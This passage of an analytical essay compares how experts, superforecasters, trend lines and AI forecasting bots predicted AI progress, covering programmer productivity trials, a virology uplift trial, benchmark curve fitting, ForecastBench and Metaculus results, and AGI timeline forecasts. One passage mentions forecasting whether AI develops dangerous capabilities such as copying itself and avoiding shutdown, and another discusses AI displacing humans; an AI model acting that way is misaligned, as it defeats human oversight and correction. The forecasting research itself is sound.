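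In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Programmers in the 2025 trial thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast when the real figure was 0.84, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents did the same, their true speed-up would be about 2, so tasks would take about half as long. That would be a bigger saving than the experts predicted for early 2025, but nobody knows whether people still misjudge newer tools by the same factor.

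Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him, and his assumption looks doubtful because programmers who could use AI in the 2025 trial wrote 47% more lines per hour of expected work and still took longer to finish.

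The experts' forecast may therefore have been about a year too early. It was still wrong about the tools METR had asked about.

### A virology test and a laboratory trial

Forecasts about AI in biology cover both test scores and practical help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a study in which FRI surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. FRI asked them when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to the summary, both groups expected to wait until 2030, so it doesn't show which group forecast better.

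Matching an individual virologist was much easier. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. The blog post *AI and Biological Risk* gives o3's score as 43.8%, compared with an average of 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own fields. Participants may therefore have misjudged how good AI already was as much as how fast it was improving.

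The experts and superforecasters also forecast how a high AI score would affect the risk of an epidemic. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists' score. The superforecasters' estimate rose from 0.38% to 0.7%. These forecasts are nearly impossible to check. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, a forecast of 0.3% will score only 0.012 points better than one of 1.5% on the log score.

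A trial of whether AI helps people in a laboratory is easier to score. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus. Half could use the internet but no AI, while the other half could also use the leading models, including o3, without the usual safety filters.

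The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference wasn't statistically significant. AI did seem to help with parts of the work. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and 68.8% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

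FRI had collected forecasts of this result before it was known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table shows the median forecasts and the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned the trial. The median biosecurity expert was between the other two groups.

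| | Without AI | With AI | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.15 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.33 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.00 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

Every group overestimated both success rates, and the superforecasters came closest on each. But the virologists came closest on the ratio, which measures the relative benefit of AI, and their forecast of 1.33 was also close to the pooled estimate of 1.4. Their big mistake was to overestimate the novices, perhaps because people with years of laboratory experience forget how hard the work is to learn. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups, so this ranking is tentative.

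The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed. If the true success rate with AI had been the superforecasters' 16%, four or fewer successes out of 77 would happen only about 0.4% of the time. Whether they were wrong about AI's relative effect is less clear, because the 95% interval for the ratio (0.24 to 2.62) includes all the forecasts in the table.

The trial may also understate what AI can do for a practised user. One of its authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, though images might have helped the models identify problems. He still thinks the result should lower most experts' estimates of the current risk.

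Most of the forecasters revised their expectations for future trials after learning the result. They had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed in 2025, but now predicted 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. They may have overcorrected, since newer models could help novices considerably more. No one seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models yet.

### Whether forecasters expect too much of practical effects

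The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, has suggested that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short AGI timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. This would mean that forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate AI's real-world effects. The table compares the main results so far.

| Type of question | Forecast | Outcome | Forecasters expected |
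|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | too little |
| Benchmark: virology test | after 2030 | by April 2025 | too little |
| Benchmarks: AI Digest's five, 2025 | five medians | two close, two higher, one lower | slightly too little |
| Revenue of three AI companies, 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too little |
| Research output: new ML papers | several Metaculus questions | mostly lower | too much |
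| Public concern, 2025 | 2% | 0.625% | too much |
| Productivity: programmers' time | 38% less | 19% more | too much |
| Productivity: novices' success with AI | 27% | 5.2% | too much |

Revenue is the obvious exception, since it is a real effect and even AI Digest's bullish respondents expected far too little of it.

Revenue isn't a good measure of productivity, because it measures what customers pay and not what they gain. The programmers in METR's study believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and people who believe that will keep paying for it. Revenue can also grow because more people use AI, without any of them getting more out of it. But forecasters still failed to foresee how quickly people would start paying for AI, so a general claim about real effects does not hold.

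A bigger problem with the comparison is that the benchmark and revenue questions were about growth, whereas both trials measured how useful existing tools already were. A forecaster could easily overestimate how useful AI is today while underestimating how fast it is improving. The questions about public concern and new papers did involve growth, but their answers depend on voters' priorities and academics' publishing habits, so they are poor measures of AI's usefulness.

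Forecasters' overestimates of trial results may have little to do with AI. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science generally. People usually test an intervention because they have some reason to think it works, and forecasters may give that reason too much weight.

The AI Digest survey's low forecast for OpenAI's chemical and biological risk rating also doesn't show that respondents underestimated AI's real effects, because the rating is the company's judgment about its own models. Epoch AI takes the forecast as a sign that respondents underestimated how much AI could help novices, and cites a study, apparently FRI's, in support. But FRI's participants underestimated a test score. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological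 harm.

A fair test of the claim needs forecasts of how quickly AI's practical effects will grow. LEAP's question about AI-assisted work comes closest, and its panellists seem to have expected too much growth from a starting figure that was too low. METR's May survey includes another such forecast. Respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. They were predicting a rise of 25% after one of 54% the year before, a slowdown like the one LEAP's experts predicted for METR's time horizon. METR can repeat the question next March, but the answers will still be respondents' own estimates.

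## Trend lines and AI systems as forecasters

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while the start-up FutureSearch sells an AI system's forecast for a few dollars. Extending a trend line costs almost nothing. Human panels are worth paying for only if they forecast AI progress better than these cheaper sources do.

### Fitting an S-curve to a benchmark

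A straight line through past scores eventually passes 100%. An S-curve avoids this because it flattens out near the ceiling. To fit one, write s for the score as a fraction and convert each past record to log-odds:

L = ln(s / (1 − s)).

Log-odds have no upper limit, so one can fit a straight line to them, L = a + bt, where t is the date. The usual method chooses the a and b that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. One then reads off L for a future date and converts it back to a score:

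s = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

By July 2022, Minerva had raised the record on the MATH benchmark to 50.3%, from about 7% in March 2021. In log-odds, that is a rise from −2.59 to 0.01 over 15 months, or 0.173 a month. Another 12 months at that rate gives 2.09, or a score of 89%. The actual result was 69.6%. The table compares the 89% forecast with others that could have been made in July 2022.

| Method | Forecast for June 2023 | Miss in points |
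|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 19.3 too low |
| S-curve | 89% | 19.4 too high |
| Straight line | 85% | 15.4 too high |
| Straight line at 60% of the past speed | 71% | 1.4 too high |
| Hypermind crowd | 64.1% | 5.5 too low |
| Metaculus | 74% | 4.4 too high |

Both human crowds easily beat the S-curve, the plain straight line and the no-change rule. The slowed-down line did best, but Steinhardt had guessed its 60% figure, so its success reflects his judgment as much as the trend.

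The S-curve did badly because it extrapolated a single jump as if it were steady progress. A curve fitted a week before Minerva appeared, when the record was still about 7%, would have been flat and given a forecast of 7% for June 2023. The Minerva paper alone would therefore have raised the forecast by 82 points.

Log-odds are still a good way to think about low scores. Todd says one of his mistakes was not appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big an improvement as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. In log-odds, the three rises are 0.71, 0.81 and 0.20, so he is roughly right. A forecaster who counts percentage points will dismiss early progress on a hard benchmark.

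### Fitting a doubling time

METR's time horizon has no ceiling at 100%, so the calculation is simpler. One fits a straight line to the base-2 logarithm of each record model's horizon against its release date. The slope is the number of doublings per day, and one divided by the slope is the doubling time in days. For example, if the horizon grows from one hour to eight hours in a year, it has doubled three times, or once every four months.

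The result depends heavily on where the line starts. METR's January 2026 table gives a doubling time of about 197 days for models since 2019 and 89 days for models since 2024. The longest horizon METR had reported by the middle of that month was 4 hours 49 minutes, or 4.82 hours, and 351 days remained until the end of the year. The two doubling times therefore give

4.82 × 2^(351/197) = 17 hours

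and

4.82 × 2^(351/89) = 74 hours.

Either starting year is defensible. The longer series contains more models, so one unusual model affects the trend less, but it includes years when progress was slower. The shorter series reflects a change of pace sooner, but if an analyst chooses 2024 after noticing that progress sped up that year, that choice partly determines the result.

People who "just follow the trend" are therefore still exercising judgment. Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours was between the two lines, as were many of Todd's early forecasts, which turned out too low. The median LEAP expert's April forecast was close to the slower line, and all of these forecasters could have said they were extrapolating.

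### Where trend lines fail

A new benchmark may have too few results to fit a trend line. FrontierMath's record was only 2% until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems. There was hardly any trend to extend before that announcement, and even with o3's result included, the trend was a single jump.

Benchmark ceilings cause a different problem. An S-curve normally assumes that a perfect score is possible, but some benchmarks contain broken or unsolvable problems. All the models Epoch AI had run on SWE-bench Verified had together solved only 87% of its problems. A forecaster can fit a curve with a lower ceiling, c, by using ln(s / (c − s)), where s is the score, but has to guess c, and the guess matters most when scores are already high. METR's suite has a similar limit because it contains few very long tasks, so the starting point of a trend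 line extended from Claude Opus 4.6 would have been uncertain by a factor of 12.

Benchmarks also change while people are tracking them, as OSWorld did in 2025. A subtler change affected ForecastBench, FRI's test of AI forecasters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of ForecastBench data, found that the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and had not changed. The scale depends on the difficulty of all the questions in the pool, and the pool had become harder. A trend line through those scores would make superforecasters appear to be losing skill rapidly.

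### Whether people beat the trend

In the XPT, a trend rule did about as well as people across all the questions, but FRI's summary gives no separate comparison for AI. No one seems to have published a large set of benchmark forecasts made by curve fitting and scored against human forecasts on the same questions. There are only scattered cases, such as MATH in 2023, where the human crowds were more accurate.

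Trend lines did better than LEAP's three groups at predicting when AI would catch up with superforecasters. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Alexander (2026) says people who extend lines on graphs had long expected this in 2026 or 2027, while the LEAP groups' medians ranged from 2028 to 2033. Individual opinions varied more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* contrasts the statistician Nate Silver, who expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, with the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two.

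The trend line looks closer than any of the three medians, even though LEAP asked about beating the superforecasters' score and AI systems probably only matched it in July 2026. The trend line had more to go on than it did for MATH, because many models had taken the test and the best scores had risen fairly steadily. This suggests trusting trend lines more on established measures with many results, but two cases are too few to show it.

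### Parity on ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", generated from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics, and half are "market questions" taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The best entries add further steps to prompting a chatbot. The leading one, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information, gets forecasts from several models and has another model combine them.

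The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the one-sided p-value was 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

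The two sides answered different questions, however, because the 39 superforecasters, according to Dominus, forecast only once. To compare them on market questions, FRI adjusts for difficulty:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score.

On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, where lower is better. Subtracting the market's score from theirs gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score is −0.0220, so both did slightly better than the market on their own sets of questions.

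Forecasters see a market price from ten days before the forecast is due, and Dominus found that 442 of the 527 AI entries did significantly worse than that price. The apparent skill of FRI's own baseline models on market questions came mostly from the traders' price. They scored about 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on a scale where answering 50% to everything scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

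Cassi and the superforecasters are the exceptions, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 for beating the price. Dominus found that neither result is statistically significant after correcting for testing 527 entries, but took both seriously because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, who were the human reference group from the start, but a weaker one for Cassi, which FRI singled out because it topped the same leaderboard.

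Good Judgment Inc had already criticised the age of the human forecasts. Its *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, and it also objects to the choice of questions. FRI values market questions because many need judgment about one-off events, but its examples include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment points out that one can answer these with sports databases and climate records.

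The objection about questions seems right, and FRI acknowledges that AI may have an advantage on dataset questions, where looking up figures and calculating base rates helps a lot. The objection about teamwork is harder to assess. The human score is the median of many people's forecasts, and as a reader of FRI's earlier post noted, a crowd's median usually beats an individual, so comparing it with one model already favors the humans. FRI plans a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which will at least remove the two-year gap.

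### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus runs a test that avoids much of this difficulty, because people and AI systems answer the same questions at nearly the same time. In its FutureEval tournaments, ten professional forecasters with excellent records on the site compete against the ten best bots. Metaculus chooses the bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so the comparison doesn't reward bots that were merely lucky on the shared ones. It combines each side's forecasts into one and calculates

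score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

for whatever actually happened. The first five scores come from *FutureEval Spring Results* and the last from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bots' average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
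| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did. At −0.26, the difference is about a quarter of one percent. The summer result has a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which is practically no evidence that the professionals were better, though it doesn't prove that the two groups were equal. The spring tournament had 99 shared questions and a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a modest lead for either side.

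These scores also show how badly a trend line fitted to a few noisy points can forecast. The bots seemed to fall further behind over the first four seasons, and a straight line fitted to those scores gives about −30 for early 2026, when the actual score was −1.25. In February 2026, before the spring tournament had ended, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass the professionals by mid-2027. The summer score suggests that date may be too late, although the projection seems to be based on models using a standard prompt, whereas many competing bots have extra research tools.

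Individual professionals did better than the team scores suggest. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. In the spring, the professionals had three days per question and could discuss it with each other, while bots had 90 minutes. Adding more bots to a team didn't help much. Wilson found that a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, presumably because the weaker ones shared errors that averaging can't remove.

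On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth in the seasonal contest, which is open to hundreds of people and bots. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The Cup is a weaker test of skill than FutureEval because it rewards entrants for answering many questions and keeping their forecasts up to date, which is tedious for humans but easy for software. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own bots finished 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup, but it also finished 33rd of the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so nearly all the entrants it beat had answered fewer. Telling the Future, whose author works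 with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such wins to exhibition results.

### Whether AI systems can forecast AI progress

All these tests consist mostly of general questions. FutureEval's spring tournament covered 17 categories, one of them AI, but the results include no separate score for it. The 99 shared questions average about six per category, too few to be informative. Some questions also mention AI companies without being about AI progress, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by March. No published test seems to score AI systems specifically on forecasts of AI capabilities, so nobody knows whether they beat ML researchers, superforecasters or a trend line at this.

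The little available evidence isn't encouraging. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Todd says an AI system seems to have solved one in September, although formal validation could take several years. If the proof holds up, human and AI forecasters will have made the same mistake. However, events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and this example was chosen after the fact.

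AI systems may share the human bias because of how they are prompted. In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus tells them that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for most questions, and it probably helps with many questions about AI, such as whether a law will pass by a deadline. On questions about benchmark records, it pulls forecasts toward no change, and in the MATH example a forecast of no change would have been 19 points too low.

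Researchers at FRI told Astral Codex Ten that instructing the system to assume fast AI progress doesn't correct the bias, because the system just raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply for each. A better test would give AI systems the same questions as LEAP's panel or AI Digest's respondents, record their answers before the deadlines, and include a trend line whose starting year was fixed in advance.

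## Does near-term accuracy carry over to longer horizons?

Forecasters who differ by a few months about next year's AI can differ by decades about when AGI will arrive. The table gives median dates from Metaculus, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project, and the eighth wave of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in spring 2026.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
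|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | the same | 2047 |
| Metaculus | summer 2026 | first "general AI system" | November 2030 |
| Metaculus | summer 2026 | first "weakly general" system, a lower bar | September 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2030 |
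| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |

ML researchers' forecast date for machines that can do every task was 2047 in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and 2042 in its December 2024 survey.

These milestones differ. LEAP's AGI is a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Metaculus's general AI must be a single system that can, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. An Automated Coder, which is narrower than either, exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI Futures Project reserves "AGI" for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which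 it expects to come later.

The forecasts also assume different conditions. The median LEAP expert gives an 80% chance that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, and the median date of 2050 assumes that this happens. Under the same assumption, experts give a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Without it, the chance is about 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 75% = 60% by 2065, so it reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they multiply medians of separate answers. The AI Futures Project decided in August to forecast what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, which makes its dates earlier.

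Even so, wording can't explain most of the gap. By the same arithmetic, LEAP's median expert gives AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in the AI Futures Project's August update, gives an Automated Coder a 60% chance of existing by January 2030.

A group's forecast date can also move a lot within a year. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the Metaculus question behind the September 2027 figure, had a median of October 2027 in late October 2025. By 20 June 2026, Metaculus users had moved it to June 2028, and later that summer they moved it more than nine months earlier. On Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies Metaculus's definition of general AI, traders have given an average date of 2036. This is later than Metaculus's 2030 partly because an average falls later than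 a median when some of the probability stretches towards 2100.

### Two direct tests

If the best near-term forecasters tended to hold one of these views, that would be a reason to prefer it. Two studies have tested whether they do, but neither could check whether good near-term forecasters are also right about the distant future, because the outcomes aren't known yet.

The XPT's participants disagreed widely about long-run risk, most of all about AI. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. Once 38 of the shorter-range questions had resolved, FRI split the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their views on the risks by 2100. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between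 accuracy and these views were all close to zero and that none was statistically significant.

A real link could still be there. The accuracy scores contain a lot of luck, which weakens any correlation with them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting skill. Suppose the true correlation between skill and a view about AI risk is 0.4. If reliability is 50%, the observed correlation should be about 0.28, but if it is 10%, it should be only about 0.13. With 169 participants a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant, so in the second case the test would probably miss the link.

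The mix of subjects could also hide a link between near-term accuracy and views about AI risk, since optimism about technology led to more accurate forecasts on AI benchmarks but not on climate technology. If the optimists also had distinctive views about AI risk, their good and bad results would partly cancel out.

Karger and colleagues, in the peer-reviewed paper on the tournament, found another reason to expect no correlation. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but their short-range forecasts were not extreme. Because they answered the short-range questions much as others did, those questions can't do much to distinguish them from other participants. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when embarrassing feedback is far off. Alternatively, the worried participants may have expected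 the danger to arrive after the short-range questions had closed.

The AI Digest survey for 2025 allows a test that uses only questions about AI. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the benchmark questions, the first group had a mean score of −0.014 and the second had +0.059, where higher is better. The p-value was 0.39, so chance could easily explain the gap.

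This null result is more informative than the XPT's in one way, because it rules out a large difference between the groups in 2025. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.085, so a 95% interval for the second group's advantage runs from roughly −0.09 to +0.24. That is small compared with the range of individual scores on the leaderboard, which ran from about −6 to 2.

But 2025 was only one year. Epoch AI also found that people who expected machine intelligence by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. The actual scores happened to land near the middle of everyone's forecasts, so people who expected too much were about as far off as people who expected too little. Those who expected machine intelligence by 2030 would probably have been more accurate on most of the benchmarks at once if models had improved much faster, and less accurate if progress had stalled.

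### Agreeing on benchmarks but not on what they mean

A person can expect AGI to arrive late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, perhaps because she thinks benchmarks leave out most of what makes a worker useful. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued publicly that AGI is decades away. The two disagree largely about how much we can infer from a high score. If both correctly forecast the same score for next year, that won't help settle which of them is right about AGI.

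METR's time horizon shows how much room there is for this kind of disagreement. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that an Automated Coder needs an 80% time horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours. The record was 1.5 hours when LEAP's spring survey opened. Getting from one to the other takes

log₂(2,000 / 1.5) = 10.4 doublings.

At four months per doubling, which is Kokotajlo's estimate of the present pace, AI would get there in late 2029. At 7.1 months, the pace implied by the median LEAP expert's forecast for 2026, it would take until mid-2032. (Kokotajlo's own date is earlier than either, since the project's model allows progress to speed up.)

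So a disagreement about pace that looks large in a forecast for December moves this milestone by less than three years. Most of the gap between 2028 and 2050 must come from other disagreements, such as whether progress will slow down and how much AGI requires beyond coding.

The one-year requirement is mostly a judgment. Kokotajlo lowered it from three years in early 2026, after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The AI Futures Project says it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August it added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which the project found somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs to all three, and they acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

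Revising a forecasting model can shift its forecast more than new data does. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that improvements to the group's model since April 2025 had shifted its median for full coding automation by roughly three to five years, and that new evidence over the same months had shifted it by less. Even accurate benchmark forecasts for 2025 would not have tested the revised parts of the model.

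### Looking for a near-term question that would settle it

FRI tried to find out which near-term events would bring the two sides' views closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in spring 2023 with 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 "concerned" participants, all domain experts.

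The participants discussed the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization by 2100. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Several of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave reasons other than the sceptics' arguments, such as the attention policymakers paid to AI after GPT-4. The two sides converged little even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarize the other's arguments well.

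The participants then looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their minds. Suppose a concerned participant at 25% picks an event to which she gives a 20% chance. If it happens, she will lower her estimate of the risk to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. Her two possible answers have to average out to her present one:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

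The further apart the two answers are, the more a forecaster expects to learn. At least half of the participants on each side had a question that Rosenberg and colleagues estimated to be about 5% to 10% as informative as being told whether AI would cause a catastrophe.

Questions that would shrink the disagreement were much harder to find. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. They expected even less narrowing from questions about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which are the subjects of most scored forecasts.

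The two sides largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned participants 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what has often happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. The concerned participants were also readier to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

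FRI chose these participants because they disagreed strongly, so the 5% may be too low for forecasters in general. The figure also depends on participants' guesses about how they would react to news, and people may be bad at predicting their own reactions. The project was about catastrophe, so we can learn less from it about AGI dates, to which a run of capability results should be more relevant.

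METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports forecasts by eight experts and ten superforecasters on whether AI progress would become three times as fast. This would require "effective compute" to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute measures how much more computing power the old methods would have needed to match a new model, so it reflects both bigger training runs and better methods.

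The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked them to assume that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%, which narrowed the gap from 12 points to 2.5. Neither group would have learned much from a score above human level on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many of them already expected one by 2027.

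The groups still disagreed widely about how such an acceleration would affect society. Superforecasters gave less than a 0.5% chance to each of four extreme events, such as the world's energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, while the experts' median was above 18% for all of them. The gap remained even when forecasters assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The medians are fragile because there were so few forecasters and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

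The pilot also distinguishes the evidence a near-term result provides from the skill of the people who predicted it. If AI does beat researchers at month-long projects, everyone will have new evidence about what comes next, including those who didn't expect that result. But someone who predicted it correctly won't necessarily be right about energy consumption.

### When the misses keep going the same way

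There is still a good argument for giving near-term results a lot of weight. The XPT's superforecasters expected too little progress on AI benchmarks, and LEAP's panellists seem to have done the same. One low forecast can be bad luck, but a group that errs in the same direction year after year is probably misjudging how fast AI is improving, and that misjudgment presumably also affected its forecast of when AGI will arrive.

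The correction could be large. LEAP's experts put AGI about 24 years away, in 2050, and implied a doubling time of 7.1 months for the rest of 2026. If the true doubling time is four months, AI is improving 1.8 times as fast as they thought. If they were wrong by that factor about everything AGI requires, and for the whole period, AGI would be about 13.5 years away, in about 2040.

Some forecasters revise this way. In early 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Together with other changes, this moved Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

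Repeated surprises can also make a forecaster rethink how progress works. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* argues that month-long tasks break into smaller pieces fairly easily, and that projects requiring several years of labour nearly always can and should be divided up. If so, an AI that can do the pieces may not need a new kind of ability to do the whole. A forecaster who had assumed that each increase in task length would be as hard to achieve as the last would have reason to change every later date in the forecast.

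However, forecasters have been surprised by more than benchmark results. They also overestimated how much AI would speed up real programming work in METR's test, which is relevant because LEAP defines AGI by how well it does people's jobs. An expert who corrects for both kinds of error might put AGI closer to 2050 than to 2040.

When forecasters repeatedly underestimate progress, their errors are also stronger evidence against their own date than for anyone else's. If LEAP's experts chose 2050 because they expected slow progress, faster progress undermines that date. But Kokotajlo's date depends on a one-year time horizon being enough for an Automated Coder, and faster progress doesn't show that it is.

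The XPT's next questions resolve in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. They cover the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, labour-force participation in rich countries and the share of US output from software and information services. FRI will then be able to check whether the forecasters who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight, which nobody can yet do for AI. Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions will also have resolved by then. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much we should trust one side's forecasts for 2100 if it turns out to be mostly right about AI in 2030.

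## How to weight the groups in a longer-range forecast

Anyone who wants a single date for AGI has to decide how to combine the groups' forecasts when they disagree. They can average the forecasts, give more weight to groups with better records, or correct each group's forecast for its known bias before averaging. Nobody has shown that near-term accuracy carries over to longer horizons, so the choice rests partly on assumption.

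### The formulas

Equal weighting is the simplest procedure. Let Fᵢ(t) be the probability that group i gives to the milestone arriving by year t. With n groups, the combined forecast is

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t), with every wᵢ = 1/n.

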